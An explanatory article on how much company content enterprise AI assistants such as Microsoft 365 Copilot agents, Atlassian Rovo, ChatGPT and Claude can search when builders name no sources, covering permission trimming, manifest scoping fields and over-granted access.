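# Organisation-wide default scope in the knowledge connectors of enterprise AI assistants

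## What decides how much an enterprise assistant can read?

An enterprise AI assistant uses a large language model to answer employees' questions from their organisation's own material, such as policy documents, email, chat messages, support tickets and customer records. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office applications. The model was not trained on the organisation's material, so each time someone asks a question, the assistant searches that material and gives the model the question along with passages that look relevant. How much the assistant can read depends on what that search covers.

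Organisations also build agents, which are assistants configured for a particular job, such as answering questions about leave, with their own instructions and sources. The configuration can often include a list of the sites, folders or channels that the agent may search. In several products that list is optional, and an agent without one can search everything that its connection to the company's content covers. How worrying this is depends largely on what "everything" includes, which is usually less than the word suggests.

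### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks Copilot how much parental leave the company gives. According to Microsoft, Copilot first looks for relevant content through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach an organisation's Microsoft 365 data. It adds what it finds to the question, sends both to the model, and returns the model's answer. Microsoft uses the term *grounding* for retrieving passages from a source and giving them to the model to answer from.

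The search runs on an index, a catalogue of the content that the service builds in advance. The search matches both words and meaning. To match meaning, Microsoft converts text into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that similar passages lie close together. A search for "parental leave" can then find a page that mentions only maternity pay.

The model receives very little text at a time. Microsoft offers the search behind Copilot to other developers as the Retrieval API, which returns at most 25 results per request. But each user can make 200 requests an hour, which allows up to 5,000 results. So an agent can retrieve far more content across all the questions somebody might ask than it reads for one answer, and the total it can retrieve is what matters here.

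An assistant searches a body of content through a *knowledge connector*. The content might be in SharePoint (Microsoft's document store), a mailbox, or an outside system such as the issue tracker Jira. For outside systems, Microsoft's *Connectors overview* describes two designs. A synced connector copies items into the organisation's index and attaches an access control list (ACL) to each one, recording who may open it. A federated connector fetches content live when a user asks, without copying it, and Microsoft leaves the source system to enforce permissions.

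### Two limits on the search

An organisation-wide index contains things that most employees are not allowed to see. In SharePoint, the account that builds the index usually has full read access to the repository, because otherwise it could not index the contents (Elenjickal, 2010, *SharePoint Security*). Search therefore needs *permission trimming*, which removes results that the person searching is not allowed to open. When a query arrives, SharePoint compares the user's identity with security information that the indexing software collected earlier, according to Microsoft's *Custom security trimming for Search in SharePoint*.

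Copilot searches a single index that Microsoft builds for the whole *tenant* (an organisation's separate space in the cloud service, including its users and content), but shows each user only the results that user could already open. Other vendors do much the same. According to *Content security in AI Search*, from the IT support software company ServiceNow, this filtering is always on in its search tool and administrators cannot configure it.

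*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes a common practice in which retrieval systems filter documents by their access metadata before any text reaches the model. The model can't repeat a passage that has been filtered out, however a question is worded, because the passage isn't in the prompt. Instructing the model not to reveal salaries would offer much weaker protection.

The other limit is the *agent scope*, which is the content that an agent's configuration allows it to search, regardless of who is asking. The agent's builder sets this scope in a settings page or in a *manifest*, the configuration file that declares the agent's instructions, capabilities and sources. Developers who call the Retrieval API can also set a scope by adding a filter to the request, for example to limit the search to one folder.

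Trimming cannot replace a scope because it does not take the user's task into account. Suppose an HR manager who is allowed to open the payroll files asks a leave-policy agent about public holidays. The payroll files still pass trimming, and only a scope would keep them out of the search.

### Delegated and application permissions

Whether the user's own access limits the assistant depends on the type of permission the assistant has. Someone must grant a program permissions before it can read anything in Microsoft 365. With a *delegated permission*, the program acts for a signed-in user and can reach no more than that user can. With an *application permission*, it uses its own identity, so no signed-in user's access limits it.

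A permission's name does not always show which type of access it grants. Microsoft gives the example of Files.Read.All, which exists in both delegated and application forms. With the delegated form, an application acting for a user can read the files that user can already open. With the application form, it can read any file in the organisation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives the same explanation to administrators connecting Claude to Microsoft 365. The connector requests the delegated form of Files.Read.All, so Claude can read the files the signed-in person can open, which may be a small part of the tenant.

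With delegated access, both the user and the program need authorisation. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* uses a Venn diagram to show that the program's effective permission is the overlap between what the user may do and what the program may do. This overlap is a safeguard, but it does little to limit an agent to what its task requires. Files.Read.All covers every file, so an agent with that permission can read every file Tom can read. A developer who uses the Retrieval API cannot request less, because Microsoft requires both Files.Read.All and Sites.Read.All for SharePoint content, so any narrowing has to come from the filter.

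Application permissions are appropriate for some software that runs in the background with nobody signed in. Microsoft's on-premises indexing software (called the "connector agent", though it is not an AI agent) works this way, and Microsoft accepts only application permissions for it. A single product can thus contain both types, with a background service that reads widely to fill the index and a search that trims the results for each person. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* says that if people would ordinarily sign in to a program to handle their own files or mail, the developer must choose delegated access and never application-only access.

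### Measuring the excess

Some notation makes the two limits easier to compare. Let P(u) be the set of items that user u may open, S(a) the scope of agent a, and N the set of items that the agent's task needs. Where trimming applies, the agent can retrieve for that user only what lies in both P(u) and S(a):

reachable set = P(u) ∩ S(a)

The over-grant is whatever remains of the reachable set after taking out the items the task needs:

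over-grant = (P(u) ∩ S(a)) ∖ N

If the builder sets no scope and the product treats that as permission to search everything, the assistant's scope, S(a), includes everything the user is permitted to read, P(u). The assistant can then read all of P(u).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee has permission to open 40,000 items across the company's sites. An HR policy agent needs 120 of them, such as the leave policy, the expenses policy and the handbook. All 120 are on one HR site, where the employee has permission to open 700 items.

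| Scope of the HR policy agent | Reachable set | Items the task needs | Over-grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 120 | 39,880 |
| One HR site | 700 | 120 | 580 |

Limiting the scope to one named site removes about 98.5% of the over-grant, but more than four fifths of what the agent can still reach has nothing to do with its task. The count also treats all items alike, though some are more sensitive than others. If the HR site holds disciplinary records that this employee may open, the remaining 580 items could matter more than most of the 39,300 that the scope excluded.

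The reachable set depends on both the agent and the user. The same unscoped agent reaches 40,000 items for this employee, perhaps a few hundred for a new starter, and far more for a finance director. A builder who tests the agent from their own account sees only their own reachable set. P(u) slightly overestimates what a search will find, because administrators can exclude a SharePoint site from search, and an organisation-wide sharing link is not enough for Microsoft to add a file to the tenant index.

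N, the set of documents a task needs, is the hardest of the three sets to determine because it isn't stored anywhere. The system records permissions and the manifest records the scope, but the builder has to judge what belongs in N. If the builder includes too few documents, the agent will miss some it should have used.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) arrives at a similar intersection from formal access-control theory. In its model, an agent may view a resource only if a user who may view it has delegated authority to the agent and the agent has an active session in the resource's scope. In the paper's example, a user named Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent's session is in the engineering department's scope, and so is a folder that Bob may view, so the agent can view the folder. The agent loses access when the hour ends or someone removes the session from that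 scope. An agent with no scope can access nothing in this model, whereas a Copilot agent whose manifest enables SharePoint but lists no SharePoint sources gets all of them.

### Over-granting and oversharing

*Over-granting* means giving an agent more access than its task needs. It violates *least privilege*, the principle that a program or user should have only the access its task requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give an example in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. A programmer connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a code-hosting service, with an older type of access token and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools on that repository, but the token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on every repository the programmer can access. The assistant stays within the programmer's own rights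 but has far more access than the task needs.

Outside developers also request too much access. *Lost in Permissions* (2026), a study of third-party applications for Microsoft 365, found that some request read and write access to a whole tenant's directories, calendars, chats and files, even though this access has no clear connection to their declared purpose.

*Oversharing* is a different fault, and discussions of Copilot mention it much more often. It means giving people access to files that they do not need. alexpozin (2024), in *From Oversharing to Optimization*, a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, lists five common causes:

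- privacy settings that open a site to everyone in the organisation;
- default sharing options set to "everyone";
- files and folders whose permissions have drifted away from those of their site;
- sharing with a built-in group that contains everyone except outsiders;
- missing sensitivity labels, the tags that enforce rules about access and sharing.

Every item on the list concerns people's permissions or the labels on files. None concerns the configuration of an agent.

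In the notation, oversharing makes P(u) too large, and over-granting leaves S(a) too large for N. The blog post measures excess access against a person's role, which is much wider than any one task, so a company can clean up its permissions completely and still have over-granted agents. For example, the HR manager's access to payroll is correct, but the leave-policy agent doesn't need it. Conversely, a builder can carefully limit an agent to a single site, but if somebody has shared a salary spreadsheet on that site with the whole company, the agent can retrieve it for anyone who asks.

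The two faults compound each other. If careless sharing lets the employee in the example open another 5,000 files, none of them on the HR site, the unscoped agent's over-grant rises from 39,880 to 44,880, while the scoped agent's stays at 580.

People often misjudge their own P(u). *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025), which gathered reactions from staff at the Australian research agency CSIRO, quotes one respondent as saying, "I never thought I had access to [this data]". This remark can't show how common such surprise is, but it does show how it arises, since people rarely look through everything they are allowed to open and an assistant searches all of it every time.

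### What "the whole organisation's content" means

Product documentation often says that an agent without a list of sources can search everything "in the organization". When results are trimmed to the user's permissions, this means everything the person asking may open, not every file the organization holds. Microsoft says that Copilot has no tenant-wide visibility and that the signed-in user's permissions always limit its access. It applies the same rule to outside content that synced connectors bring in.

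That reading is wrong wherever trimming is absent. Some agents run on the credentials of the person who made them, and in July 2026 Microsoft was developing a feature to detect and block this (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Add knowledge sources to your declarative agent* also states that anyone who can use an agent can see answers drawn from files its builder uploaded. In such cases P(u) drops out of the formula and the reachable set is S(a), limited only by what the agent's own credentials can open.

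## What happens when a Microsoft 365 Copilot agent names no sources?

Developers define a *declarative agent* for Microsoft 365 Copilot in a manifest written in JSON, a text format for structured data. The manifest contains the agent's name and instructions, and usually a list of *capabilities*. Most capabilities let the agent search one kind of content, such as Teams messages, email, or files in SharePoint and OneDrive (where employees keep their own work files). Within a capability, the developer can add a *scoping array*, which lists the particular sites, channels or connections that the agent may search. If the developer turns on the SharePoint and OneDrive capability without listing any sources, the agent can search every file there that the user has permission to open.

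The fields and limits below are those of version 1.7 of the manifest format, which dates from May 2026 according to Microsoft's list of new features for developers. The newer version 1.8 adds the EmailActions capability, which appears in a faulty manifest that Levert (2026) repairs in *Validating an Inherited Declarative Agent with WIQD*. Each manifest declares its version, and Levert explains that this declaration determines which rules the validator and the running agent apply. An agent written for an older version therefore follows the older rules until someone migrates it.

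### Leaving out a capability, or only its list

The effect of an omission depends on what the developer leaves out. In the table, U is all the content that the SharePoint and OneDrive capability covers, and L is the part the developer lists.

| What the manifest contains | What the agent may search | Contribution to the agent scope S(a) |
|---|---|---|
| No SharePoint and OneDrive capability | None of this content | ∅ |
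| The capability without a scoping array | All of this content | U |
| The capability with a scoping array | Only the listed sites, folders or files | L |

Deleting the whole capability from the manifest removes the agent's access to SharePoint, but deleting only the array of sources gives it access to all of SharePoint. Adding one site to a manifest with no array narrows the scope from all of SharePoint to that site, and each further site widens it again.

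Microsoft gives an example of a minimal manifest for a "Repairs agent", which is instructed to look at the user's ServiceNow and Jira tickets. The manifest has no capabilities, so the agent cannot search either system. If the developer added the connector capability and nothing else, the agent could search every system the organisation has connected, including ServiceNow and Jira if they are connected.

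Now take the HR policy agent from the earlier example. Its developer might write this:

```json
{
  "version": "v1.7",
  "name": "HR policy agent",
  "description": "Answers questions about leave and expenses.",
  "instructions": "Answer only from the company's HR policies.",
  "capabilities": [
    {
      "name": "OneDriveAndSharePoint"
    }
  ]
}
```

A second version differs by one array:

```json
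{
  "version": "v1.7",
  "name": "HR policy agent",
  "description": "Answers questions about leave and expenses.",
  "instructions": "Answer only from the company's HR policies.",
  "capabilities": [
    {
      "name": "OneDriveAndSharePoint",
      "items_by_url": [
        { "url": "https://contoso.sharepoint.com/sites/HR" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

In the example, the array reduces the number of items the agent can retrieve for the employee from 40,000 to the 700 on the HR site. Both manifests include an instruction to answer only from HR policies, but that instruction doesn't limit what the search can return.

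Levert (2026), in *Scaffold a Grounded Declarative Agent from a Business Brief*, separates the two jobs in the same way. The brief for another HR policy agent permits answers only from a library of published policies. Levert puts the ban on discussing individual pay and performance in the instructions, and restricts the agent to approved policies in the manifest, with a SharePoint scope that covers only that library rather than the whole site. The manifest uses version 1.8, so the newer format still lets developers narrow SharePoint this way.

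Listing a document library is often better than listing a whole site. If the 120 policy documents in the running example had their own library, listing it would cut the over-grant from 580 items to zero. Developers can identify a source by its URL or by a set of IDs, which can specify a site, a document library within it, or a single folder or file within the library. For a hub site, which links a group of related sites, the optional `search_associated_sites` setting extends the search to the associated sites.

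### The rule for each capability

The next table gives the limits and omission rules that Microsoft documents for version 1.7.

| Capability | Scoping field | Limit on entries | Documented effect of omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| `OneDriveAndSharePoint` | `items_by_url`, `items_by_sharepoint_ids` | None stated | If both are missing, all OneDrive and SharePoint sources in the organisation |
| `GraphConnectors` | `connections` | None stated | All Copilot connectors in the organisation |
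| `TeamsMessages` | `urls` | 5 | All channels, meetings, one-to-one chats and group chats |
| `Meetings` | `items_by_id` | 5 | All meetings |
| `Email` | `folders` | None stated | None stated |
| `Email` | `shared_mailbox` | 1 | None stated |
| `Email` | `group_mailboxes` | 25 | None stated |
| `WebSearch` | `sites` | 4 | All websites |
| `Dataverse` | `knowledge_sources` | None stated | None stated |

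Copilot connectors, which appear in the manifest as `GraphConnectors`, are Microsoft's knowledge connectors to outside systems such as Jira. Microsoft describes the capability as searching "selected Copilot connectors", so it is easy to miss that an agent can search all of them if nobody has selected any. The rule also covers connectors added after the agent is published. Suppose a developer publishes the HR agent in January with no `connections` list, and an administrator connects the sales team's customer database in June. Under the documented rule, the HR agent can then search customer records for any user who has permission to see them, even though nobody has edited the agent.

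**Teams messages and meetings.** The limit of five entries can lead a developer to leave out the list. If a project agent needs eight channels, its developer can list five and accept gaps, split the work between two agents, or leave out `urls` and give the agent access to every channel and chat the user can read. A link to a whole team might solve the problem, but Microsoft is inconsistent about whether the field accepts one. It describes an entry as identifying a channel, team or meeting chat, but omits teams from its list of accepted links.

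A recurring meeting takes up only one of the five places, because an entry can be marked as a series. Microsoft's *Declarative agent manifest object*, the machine-readable file that software uses to check manifests, sets no maximum for meetings, although it does enforce the limit of five for Teams.

Microsoft describes the email capability as searching the mailboxes that the user has access to, but does not say what happens when an agent names no sources. Levert (2026) writes in *Grounding Declarative Agents with Email and Shared Mailboxes* that the agent can read the current user's entire personal mailbox and cannot be configured to read another person's. Each employee therefore gets answers from their own mail.

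The email fields affect the scope of the search differently. A `folders` list limits the agent to those folders. Microsoft specifies that a `shared_mailbox` address makes the agent search that mailbox instead of the user's own. Its description of `group_mailboxes` doesn't exclude the user's own mail, so the agent may still search it after a developer adds a group mailbox.

For shared mailboxes, Levert suggests starting with no `folders` list and adding one after seeing how the agent responds, so that early tests don't miss relevant messages. In the same post, Levert recommends narrow scopes for finished agents and warns against giving an agent access to a mailbox with five years of messages. Omitting the list is reasonable for testing, but if the developer never adds one, the agent keeps access to the whole mailbox.

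An agent with `WebSearch` and no `sites` list can search the whole public web. Omitting the list exposes no company files, and the user's permissions do not affect what the agent can search. Developers can list sites to limit which outside material the agent may rely on. Each address can go at most two levels below the domain, so a developer cannot always limit the agent to one small part of a large website.

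**Dataverse** is Microsoft's database service for business applications. Developers can use `knowledge_sources` to list the databases an agent may use, and `tables` to list the tables within each one. Microsoft doesn't say what happens when either list is missing, but its wording suggests a different default for each. It describes `knowledge_sources` as the databases "to include as knowledge", which suggests that an agent without this list has no databases. It describes `tables` as a way "to scope the agent's knowledge", which suggests that an agent without this list gets every table in the database. Until Microsoft states the rule, it is safest to fill in both lists.

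### "All sources in the organization"

Microsoft's reference for 1.7 appears inconsistent about which SharePoint content an agent can search. Microsoft first says that the capability lets an agent search "a user's SharePoint and OneDrive", but a few lines later says that an agent without a list of sources can access "all OneDrive and SharePoint sources in the organization".

The two descriptions are compatible because the second concerns only the agent scope, S(a). Microsoft's rule that the signed-in user's permissions always limit Copilot still applies, so the agent can reach everything in SharePoint and OneDrive that the user can open.

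"A user's SharePoint and OneDrive" sounds like the files that person created, but it also takes in whatever colleagues have shared with them.

Permissions limit the Teams rule in the same way. "All channels, meetings, 1:1 chats, and group chats" means the channels and chats that the person asking can already read, although the literal wording would include private conversations between other people. The wording for email is clearer because Microsoft's description of the capability mentions the user's access. Levert adds that if the person asking cannot read a shared mailbox in Exchange, Microsoft's mail service, the agent returns nothing from it, even when the manifest names that mailbox.

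Licensing also limits who can use these agents, but it does not limit what an agent retrieves for each user. A user needs either a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence or a tenant that allows metered usage, unless the agent only searches the web.

### People data and the opposite default

The `People` capability in the same format, which lets an agent look up colleagues, gives the agent less when the developer leaves a field out. By default it returns what Microsoft calls basic organisational information, such as names, email addresses, skills and the organisation chart.

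If the developer sets `include_related_content` to true, the agent also gets documents, emails and Teams messages that connect the user with the people in question. When the field is false or missing, the agent gets none of these.

Suppose an employee asks the HR policy agent who handles parental leave. With `People` in its default state, the agent can find the right colleague and their email address. With related content turned on, it could also retrieve the employee's past correspondence with that colleague, which the question doesn't require. The setting therefore gives the agent another way to reach documents and messages, and Microsoft doesn't say whether the lists under `OneDriveAndSharePoint` or `Email` would limit what it retrieves this way.

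A third option is to require the developer to fill in a field. Microsoft does this for `ScenarioModels`, a capability that selects specialised AI models for an agent and doesn't involve company content. Microsoft's reference marks the list of models as required, although the machine-readable file doesn't enforce this. The manifest format could therefore treat a missing list of sites as an error, but for SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft treats it as permission to search everything the user can open.

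### How the rule developed

The rule for missing lists has been in the format since its first version, 1.0. Microsoft's reference for that version has only three capabilities, which cover the web, SharePoint and OneDrive, and connectors. Its omission rules for SharePoint and for connectors have the same wording as those in the reference for version 1.7.

Developers had fewer ways to limit an agent's sources in version 1.0. Web search had no `sites` field, so an agent could search the whole web or none of it. Microsoft added the field in the next version. A connector entry contained only a connection ID, so an agent that needed tickets from one Jira project had to have access to the whole Jira connection.

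In version 1.4, Microsoft added filters that work inside a connection. Developers can select items by ID, URL or path, or by the name or URL of the container that holds them. They can also write a search query over the connector's own fields. For example, if a Jira connector recorded each ticket's project as its container, this fragment would limit an agent to a project called HR Helpdesk:

```json
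{
  "name": "GraphConnectors",
  "connections": [
    {
      "connection_id": "jiraTickets",
      "items_by_container_name": [
        { "container_name": "HR Helpdesk" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

These filters are optional too. If the developer names the Jira connection without adding a filter, the agent can retrieve any ticket in it that the user may open. A manifest can therefore have a `connections` list and still give the agent access to far more data than its task needs.

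Like web search, Meetings became available before its scope could be limited. The capability does not appear in version 1.4, and Microsoft lists `items_by_id` among the changes between 1.5 and 1.6, so agents on version 1.5 could search either all of a user's meetings or none of them. Version 1.6 also introduced the `include_related_content` setting for People. Version 1.7 changed nothing about scope.

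Each new list was optional, so existing manifests kept working as before and existing agents kept the same broad scope. Changing the version number in an old manifest does not narrow the agent, because somebody still has to write the list. Adding a newer field without changing the version number makes the whole manifest invalid, because the declared version doesn't recognise the field.

Version 1.6 also added `user_overrides`, which developers can use to let users switch off a capability, for instance to keep Teams messages out of an answer. For connectors, users see a switch for each available connector or group of connectors. The switches apply to whole capabilities or connectors, so users cannot use them to limit SharePoint to one site.

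### Agents built without a manifest

Many people build agents without writing a manifest. Agent Builder, a tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, lets them create a declarative agent by filling in a form or, since March 2026, by describing the agent in ordinary language for the tool to configure. Agent Builder's defaults differ from the manifest's, as Microsoft explains in *Add knowledge sources to your declarative agent*.

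In Agent Builder, a builder who wants an agent to search all websites or all Teams chats has to turn on the relevant switch, so they at least see the choice. A developer writing a manifest gets the same breadth by leaving out the list of sites or chats.

A builder can add email as a source but cannot narrow it, so an agent meant to answer from one folder must be given the whole mailbox. To restrict the agent to that folder, or to the HR team's shared mailbox, someone would have to write the manifest.

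Agent Builder turns on people data by default, but an agent defined in a manifest has no access to it unless the developer adds the `People` capability. Two HR policy agents with the same instructions and SharePoint site can therefore differ in whether they can look up colleagues, only because their builders used different tools.

Builders have been gaining more precise control over which files an agent uses. In May 2026 Microsoft added OneDrive as a knowledge source in Agent Builder and let builders select folders and up to 50 individual files. Someone building a small HR policy agent from documents in OneDrive can now select the leave policy, the expenses policy and the handbook without editing any JSON.

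## What do other enterprise assistants read when nobody narrows them?

A Copilot agent with no list of SharePoint sources can search every file its user may open, and most of Copilot's competitors have a similar default. They differ more in who can narrow the search, and how far. A builder can limit an Atlassian agent to a single page and the pages beneath it. In ChatGPT, an administrator can limit SharePoint searches to certain sites, but the limit applies to everyone in the company. Anthropic lists no way to limit Claude by site.

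The products also differ in whether their connectors are on by default. Several are, though the assistant usually can't read anything through them until the user signs in to the outside service.

### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is the AI assistant from Atlassian, the company that makes Jira and the workplace wiki Confluence. According to Atlassian's *Knowledge sources for Rovo agents*, every agent built in Rovo starts with default knowledge, meaning whatever the person using it can open at that moment. This is P(u) in the earlier notation. It grows without any change to the agent, for example when the user joins another Jira project.

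To narrow a Rovo agent, the builder turns on a switch labelled "Only reference these sources" and ticks the sources it may use. In Confluence the builder can choose a whole space (a team's section of the wiki) or one page with its child pages, and in Jira a project. The agent can then use only those sources, and the user's permissions still apply. For example, an HR policy agent could be limited to the "Leave and expenses" page and its child pages. Unlike the switches in Microsoft's Agent Builder, Rovo's switch narrows the search, so the search stays broad unless the builder turns it on.

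Administrators have less control than agent builders over which Atlassian content Rovo reads. In *Flexible Rovo Scope definition*, a request on Atlassian's public tracker, a customer complains that Rovo indexes an entire Atlassian site (the organisation's installation of Jira, Confluence and so on) as soon as someone activates it. The customer wants administrators to choose which spaces, projects and code repositories Rovo indexes, because some hold material under non-disclosure agreements or strict data-protection rules. The customer points out that builders can already make this choice for a single agent. The request has 58 votes and lists no workaround.

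The request was still unmet in June 2026, as far as the public record shows. That month Veerla (2026) asked on Atlassian's forum how to keep Rovo out of particular Jira projects, in a post titled *How to blocklist or disable Atlassian Rovo at the project level*. Arkadiusz Wroblewski, a knowledgeable user with the forum title Community Champion, replied that no such setting existed and pointed to a public suggestion asking for one. His reply is not an official answer from Atlassian.

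Another customer request, Atlassian's *Ability to restrict Rovo per App specific containers (Spaces, Projects, Folders)*, describes two coarse alternatives. An administrator can turn Rovo off for the whole site or suspend a person's access to the site, but suspension also removes their access to the other Atlassian products they use there. Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access* describes a narrower option, blocking Rovo from whole applications.

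Administrators have finer control over other companies' products than over Atlassian's own. According to Atlassian's *Manage blocklist and allowlist*, they can use an allowlist or a blocklist to keep a SharePoint site or a Google shared drive out of Rovo's index. Each connector's list holds up to 50 entries and can't include individual files or folders. The lists affect only what Rovo copies into its index. Rovo's chat can still fetch some outside content live using the person's own access, and administrators can prevent this only by changing permissions in the outside service.

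Atlassian has also built a finer control for other companies' assistants, which can connect to Jira and Confluence through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to reach outside tools and data. Administrators can block agents that connect through MCP from chosen Jira items and Confluence content. A blocked Jira item doesn't appear in the agent's searches, even if the user can open it in Jira, and an agent that requests it by name gets a message that it doesn't exist or that permission is missing. Customers are still asking for a similar control for Rovo's own index.

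### Why ChatGPT and Claude ask for every SharePoint site

ChatGPT's SharePoint app and Claude's Microsoft 365 connector both need the delegated permission Sites.Read.All, which covers every SharePoint site the signed-in user can read. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* also lists Files.Read.All as required for live access to SharePoint.

Microsoft's Sites.Selected permission, which gives an application access only to particular sites, would be the obvious way to restrict an assistant to the HR site, but neither company supports it for search. Anthropic says this is because the underlying search is tenant-wide. The connector sends its query to Microsoft's search over the whole organisation, and a permission limited to a few named sites isn't suited to such a broad search.

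OpenAI gives no reason, but it relies on the same permission. *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude*, from the independent publication Office 365 for IT Pros, also notes that SharePoint search requires Sites.Read.All. So the obstacle seems to lie in Microsoft's search rather than in either assistant.

### OpenAI's own list of sites

OpenAI provides its own filter for SharePoint. A ChatGPT administrator can write an allowlist of site collections, each made up of a SharePoint site and any subsites. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* also describes blocking chosen site collections and excluding files with certain sensitivity labels.

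OpenAI, not Microsoft, enforces the allowlist. The app still has permission to read any site the user can read, so the restriction depends on OpenAI's filter working. If Microsoft enforced the limit through Sites.Selected, a fault in ChatGPT couldn't expose sites outside the allowlist.

OpenAI doesn't explicitly say what ChatGPT can search when an administrator sets no allowlist. It describes the app as searching content that the connected account can already access, and the allowlist as a way to restrict that access. The natural reading is that without an allowlist, ChatGPT can search everything the account can open in SharePoint and in OneDrive for work.

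An administrator should be more careful about a list that exists but has nothing in it, because ChatGPT treats empty lists in different ways:

- If the list of allowed Google shared drives is explicitly empty, ChatGPT blocks every shared drive.
- If an administrator clears the lists of teams for Microsoft Teams, the restrictions those lists imposed disappear.
- If the list of email domains allowed to connect to an app is empty, accounts from any domain can connect.

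OpenAI gives no such rule for an emptied SharePoint list. Someone who has learned from Google Drive that an empty list allows nothing could clear the SharePoint list to block access and instead open every site to the connector. Testing one permitted and one restricted item after each change, as OpenAI advises, would catch the mistake.

The allowlist is also a poor fit for any single task, because everyone in the company shares it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company in the running example allows 30 site collections holding 25,000 of the 40,000 items the employee can open. The assistant then searches all 25,000 to answer a question about parental leave, because the sales and engineering teams need their sites on the same list. A Rovo builder could choose a single page for the same question.

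For some other apps, administrators can set limits on individual actions. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes "parameter constraints", which are rules about the values the model may pass to a tool. One example lets the model search only email from approved senders, and another restricts a GitHub action to the organisation's own repositories. Such a constraint can narrow a search to much less than a whole mailbox, but only if an administrator writes one.

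ChatGPT's SharePoint controls used to extend to individual folders. In October 2025 OpenAI offered a sync that copied SharePoint files into ChatGPT, and administrators could choose all files or specific sites and folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025). The corresponding sync for Google Drive had "Include all shared drives" as its default, according to OpenAI. OpenAI has since withdrawn these syncs in favour of live access. The narrowest units on its current lists are site collections for SharePoint and whole shared drives for Google Drive, so an administrator who had synced one folder can't use them to restrict live access to that folder.

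### Claude's controls go by service

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner of the organisation's Claude account first has to turn on the Microsoft 365 connector. An administrator of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, then has to approve its permissions for the whole organisation. Once a person signs in with their own Microsoft account, Claude can search their Outlook mail, Teams chats, SharePoint and OneDrive, and any shared mailboxes they have access to.

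The controls that Anthropic describes mostly turn a whole service on or off. If an administrator revokes Sites.Read.All, Claude loses all access to SharePoint. Revoking Mail.Read or Chat.Read likewise removes access to Outlook or Teams chats. Administrators can also limit the connector to certain groups of people, and users can switch off individual tools during a chat. None of these controls restricts Claude to the HR site. Anthropic's point about tenant-wide search explains why a Microsoft permission can't impose that limit, but OpenAI faces the same obstacle and still filters by site.

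An administrator can still hide a site from Claude by turning on Restricted Content Discovery in SharePoint, a setting meant to keep Copilot from using the site's content in its answers. The setting removes the site's documents from SharePoint's search results, which Claude depends on. Office 365 for IT Pros keeps the draft chapters of its book on a site with this setting turned on. When it asked Claude to find information about the book, Claude listed files from other sites and none from that one. This was one test in one organisation, but the result is what one would expect from how the setting works. Because the setting hides the site from Claude for every question, it suits sites that no assistant should search but is little help in narrowing a search to a particular task.

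Anthropic's version for US government agencies comes closer to making the administrator choose. On its settings page, the administrator must select at least one Microsoft permission for the connector to request, but Anthropic has already ticked eight, including Sites.Read.All, Files.Read.All and Mail.Read. An administrator who accepts these defaults gives Claude read access to mail, calendars, files, sites, chats and online meetings, within each user's own permissions.

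### Connectors that arrive switched on

In January 2026, Microsoft released a preview of seven federated connectors, which let Copilot read outside services live, and enabled them by default in every tenant. They covered Canva, HubSpot, Linear, Intercom, Notion, Google Calendar and Google Contacts. Administrators could see them from 12 January and users from 29 January.

The connectors kept the same default when Microsoft released them generally in the spring. They had worked only in Copilot's Researcher agent, but the release extended them to its main chat and Excel. Microsoft's announcement, which the German IT company itelio reposted in *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), gave late April to late May as the dates for the rollout to users and listed two new financial data providers, Moody's and LSEG.

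The default also covers connectors that Microsoft adds later, as systems engineer Tobias Asböck explains in *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default* (2026) on his blog, Topedia. By about September 2026 his own tenant showed 167 connectors, as a screenshot in Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)* (2026) shows. Administrators get seven days to review each new connector before users see it. An organisation that approved the original seven connectors and did not review later ones would have far more available by the autumn.

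Copilot still prompts each user to sign in to a service such as Notion with their own credentials. It reads nothing from Notion until they do, and then only what their account can read. "Enabled by default" therefore means that Microsoft offers the connection to everyone without waiting for an administrator to approve it. This is a much weaker default than an unscoped SharePoint capability, which can search from the first question.

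Once the person has signed in, though, the search is broad again. Microsoft lists controls that let administrators disable a connector or limit it to certain groups of users, and a user can turn the source off. None of these controls limits a connector to part of the outside service. Someone who connects Notion for one project's notes may therefore let Copilot search every Notion page they can open.

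Microsoft's newer "self-serve sync connectors" have a narrower default. The first two cover Jira and Confluence, and Microsoft scheduled their general release for October 2026. Each user signs in, and Microsoft copies content from their account into an index that only that user can search. From Jira, it copies only items created or changed in the past 90 days. From Confluence, it copies the user's whole personal space but applies the same 90-day limit to shared spaces. Topedia reports that Microsoft describes these connectors as "pre-enabled" too, but Asböck couldn't see how that would work, since an administrator must configure both first.

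ChatGPT's apps are on by default on the Business plan. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, OpenAI generally leaves new apps off until an administrator reviews them, but since summer 2026 new workspaces have started with some popular apps on. As with the federated connectors, each user has to sign in to the outside service before ChatGPT can read from it.

### Gemini and Glean

Gemini, Google's assistant, follows the same rule inside Google Workspace, the company's office suite. It has the same access to Workspace data as its user, including Drive files others have shared with them and calendar events they can view. Google lets administrators block Gemini's access to some or all of that data.

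Glean, which sells a search tool and assistant that work across a company's applications, lets administrators set rules to include or exclude SharePoint sites. A rule can use a pattern to cover every site under a given address, including deeper subsites. Glean keeps patterns and exact addresses in separate lists and warns that it doesn't combine them, so an administrator who switches to patterns has to carry over any exclusions that still matter.

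Rovo, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all search without anyone naming a site, space or folder. The user's own access then limits what they can read. Microsoft, which competes with most of these companies, also reports in its comparison of Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise that none of the four can reach a file the user can't open.

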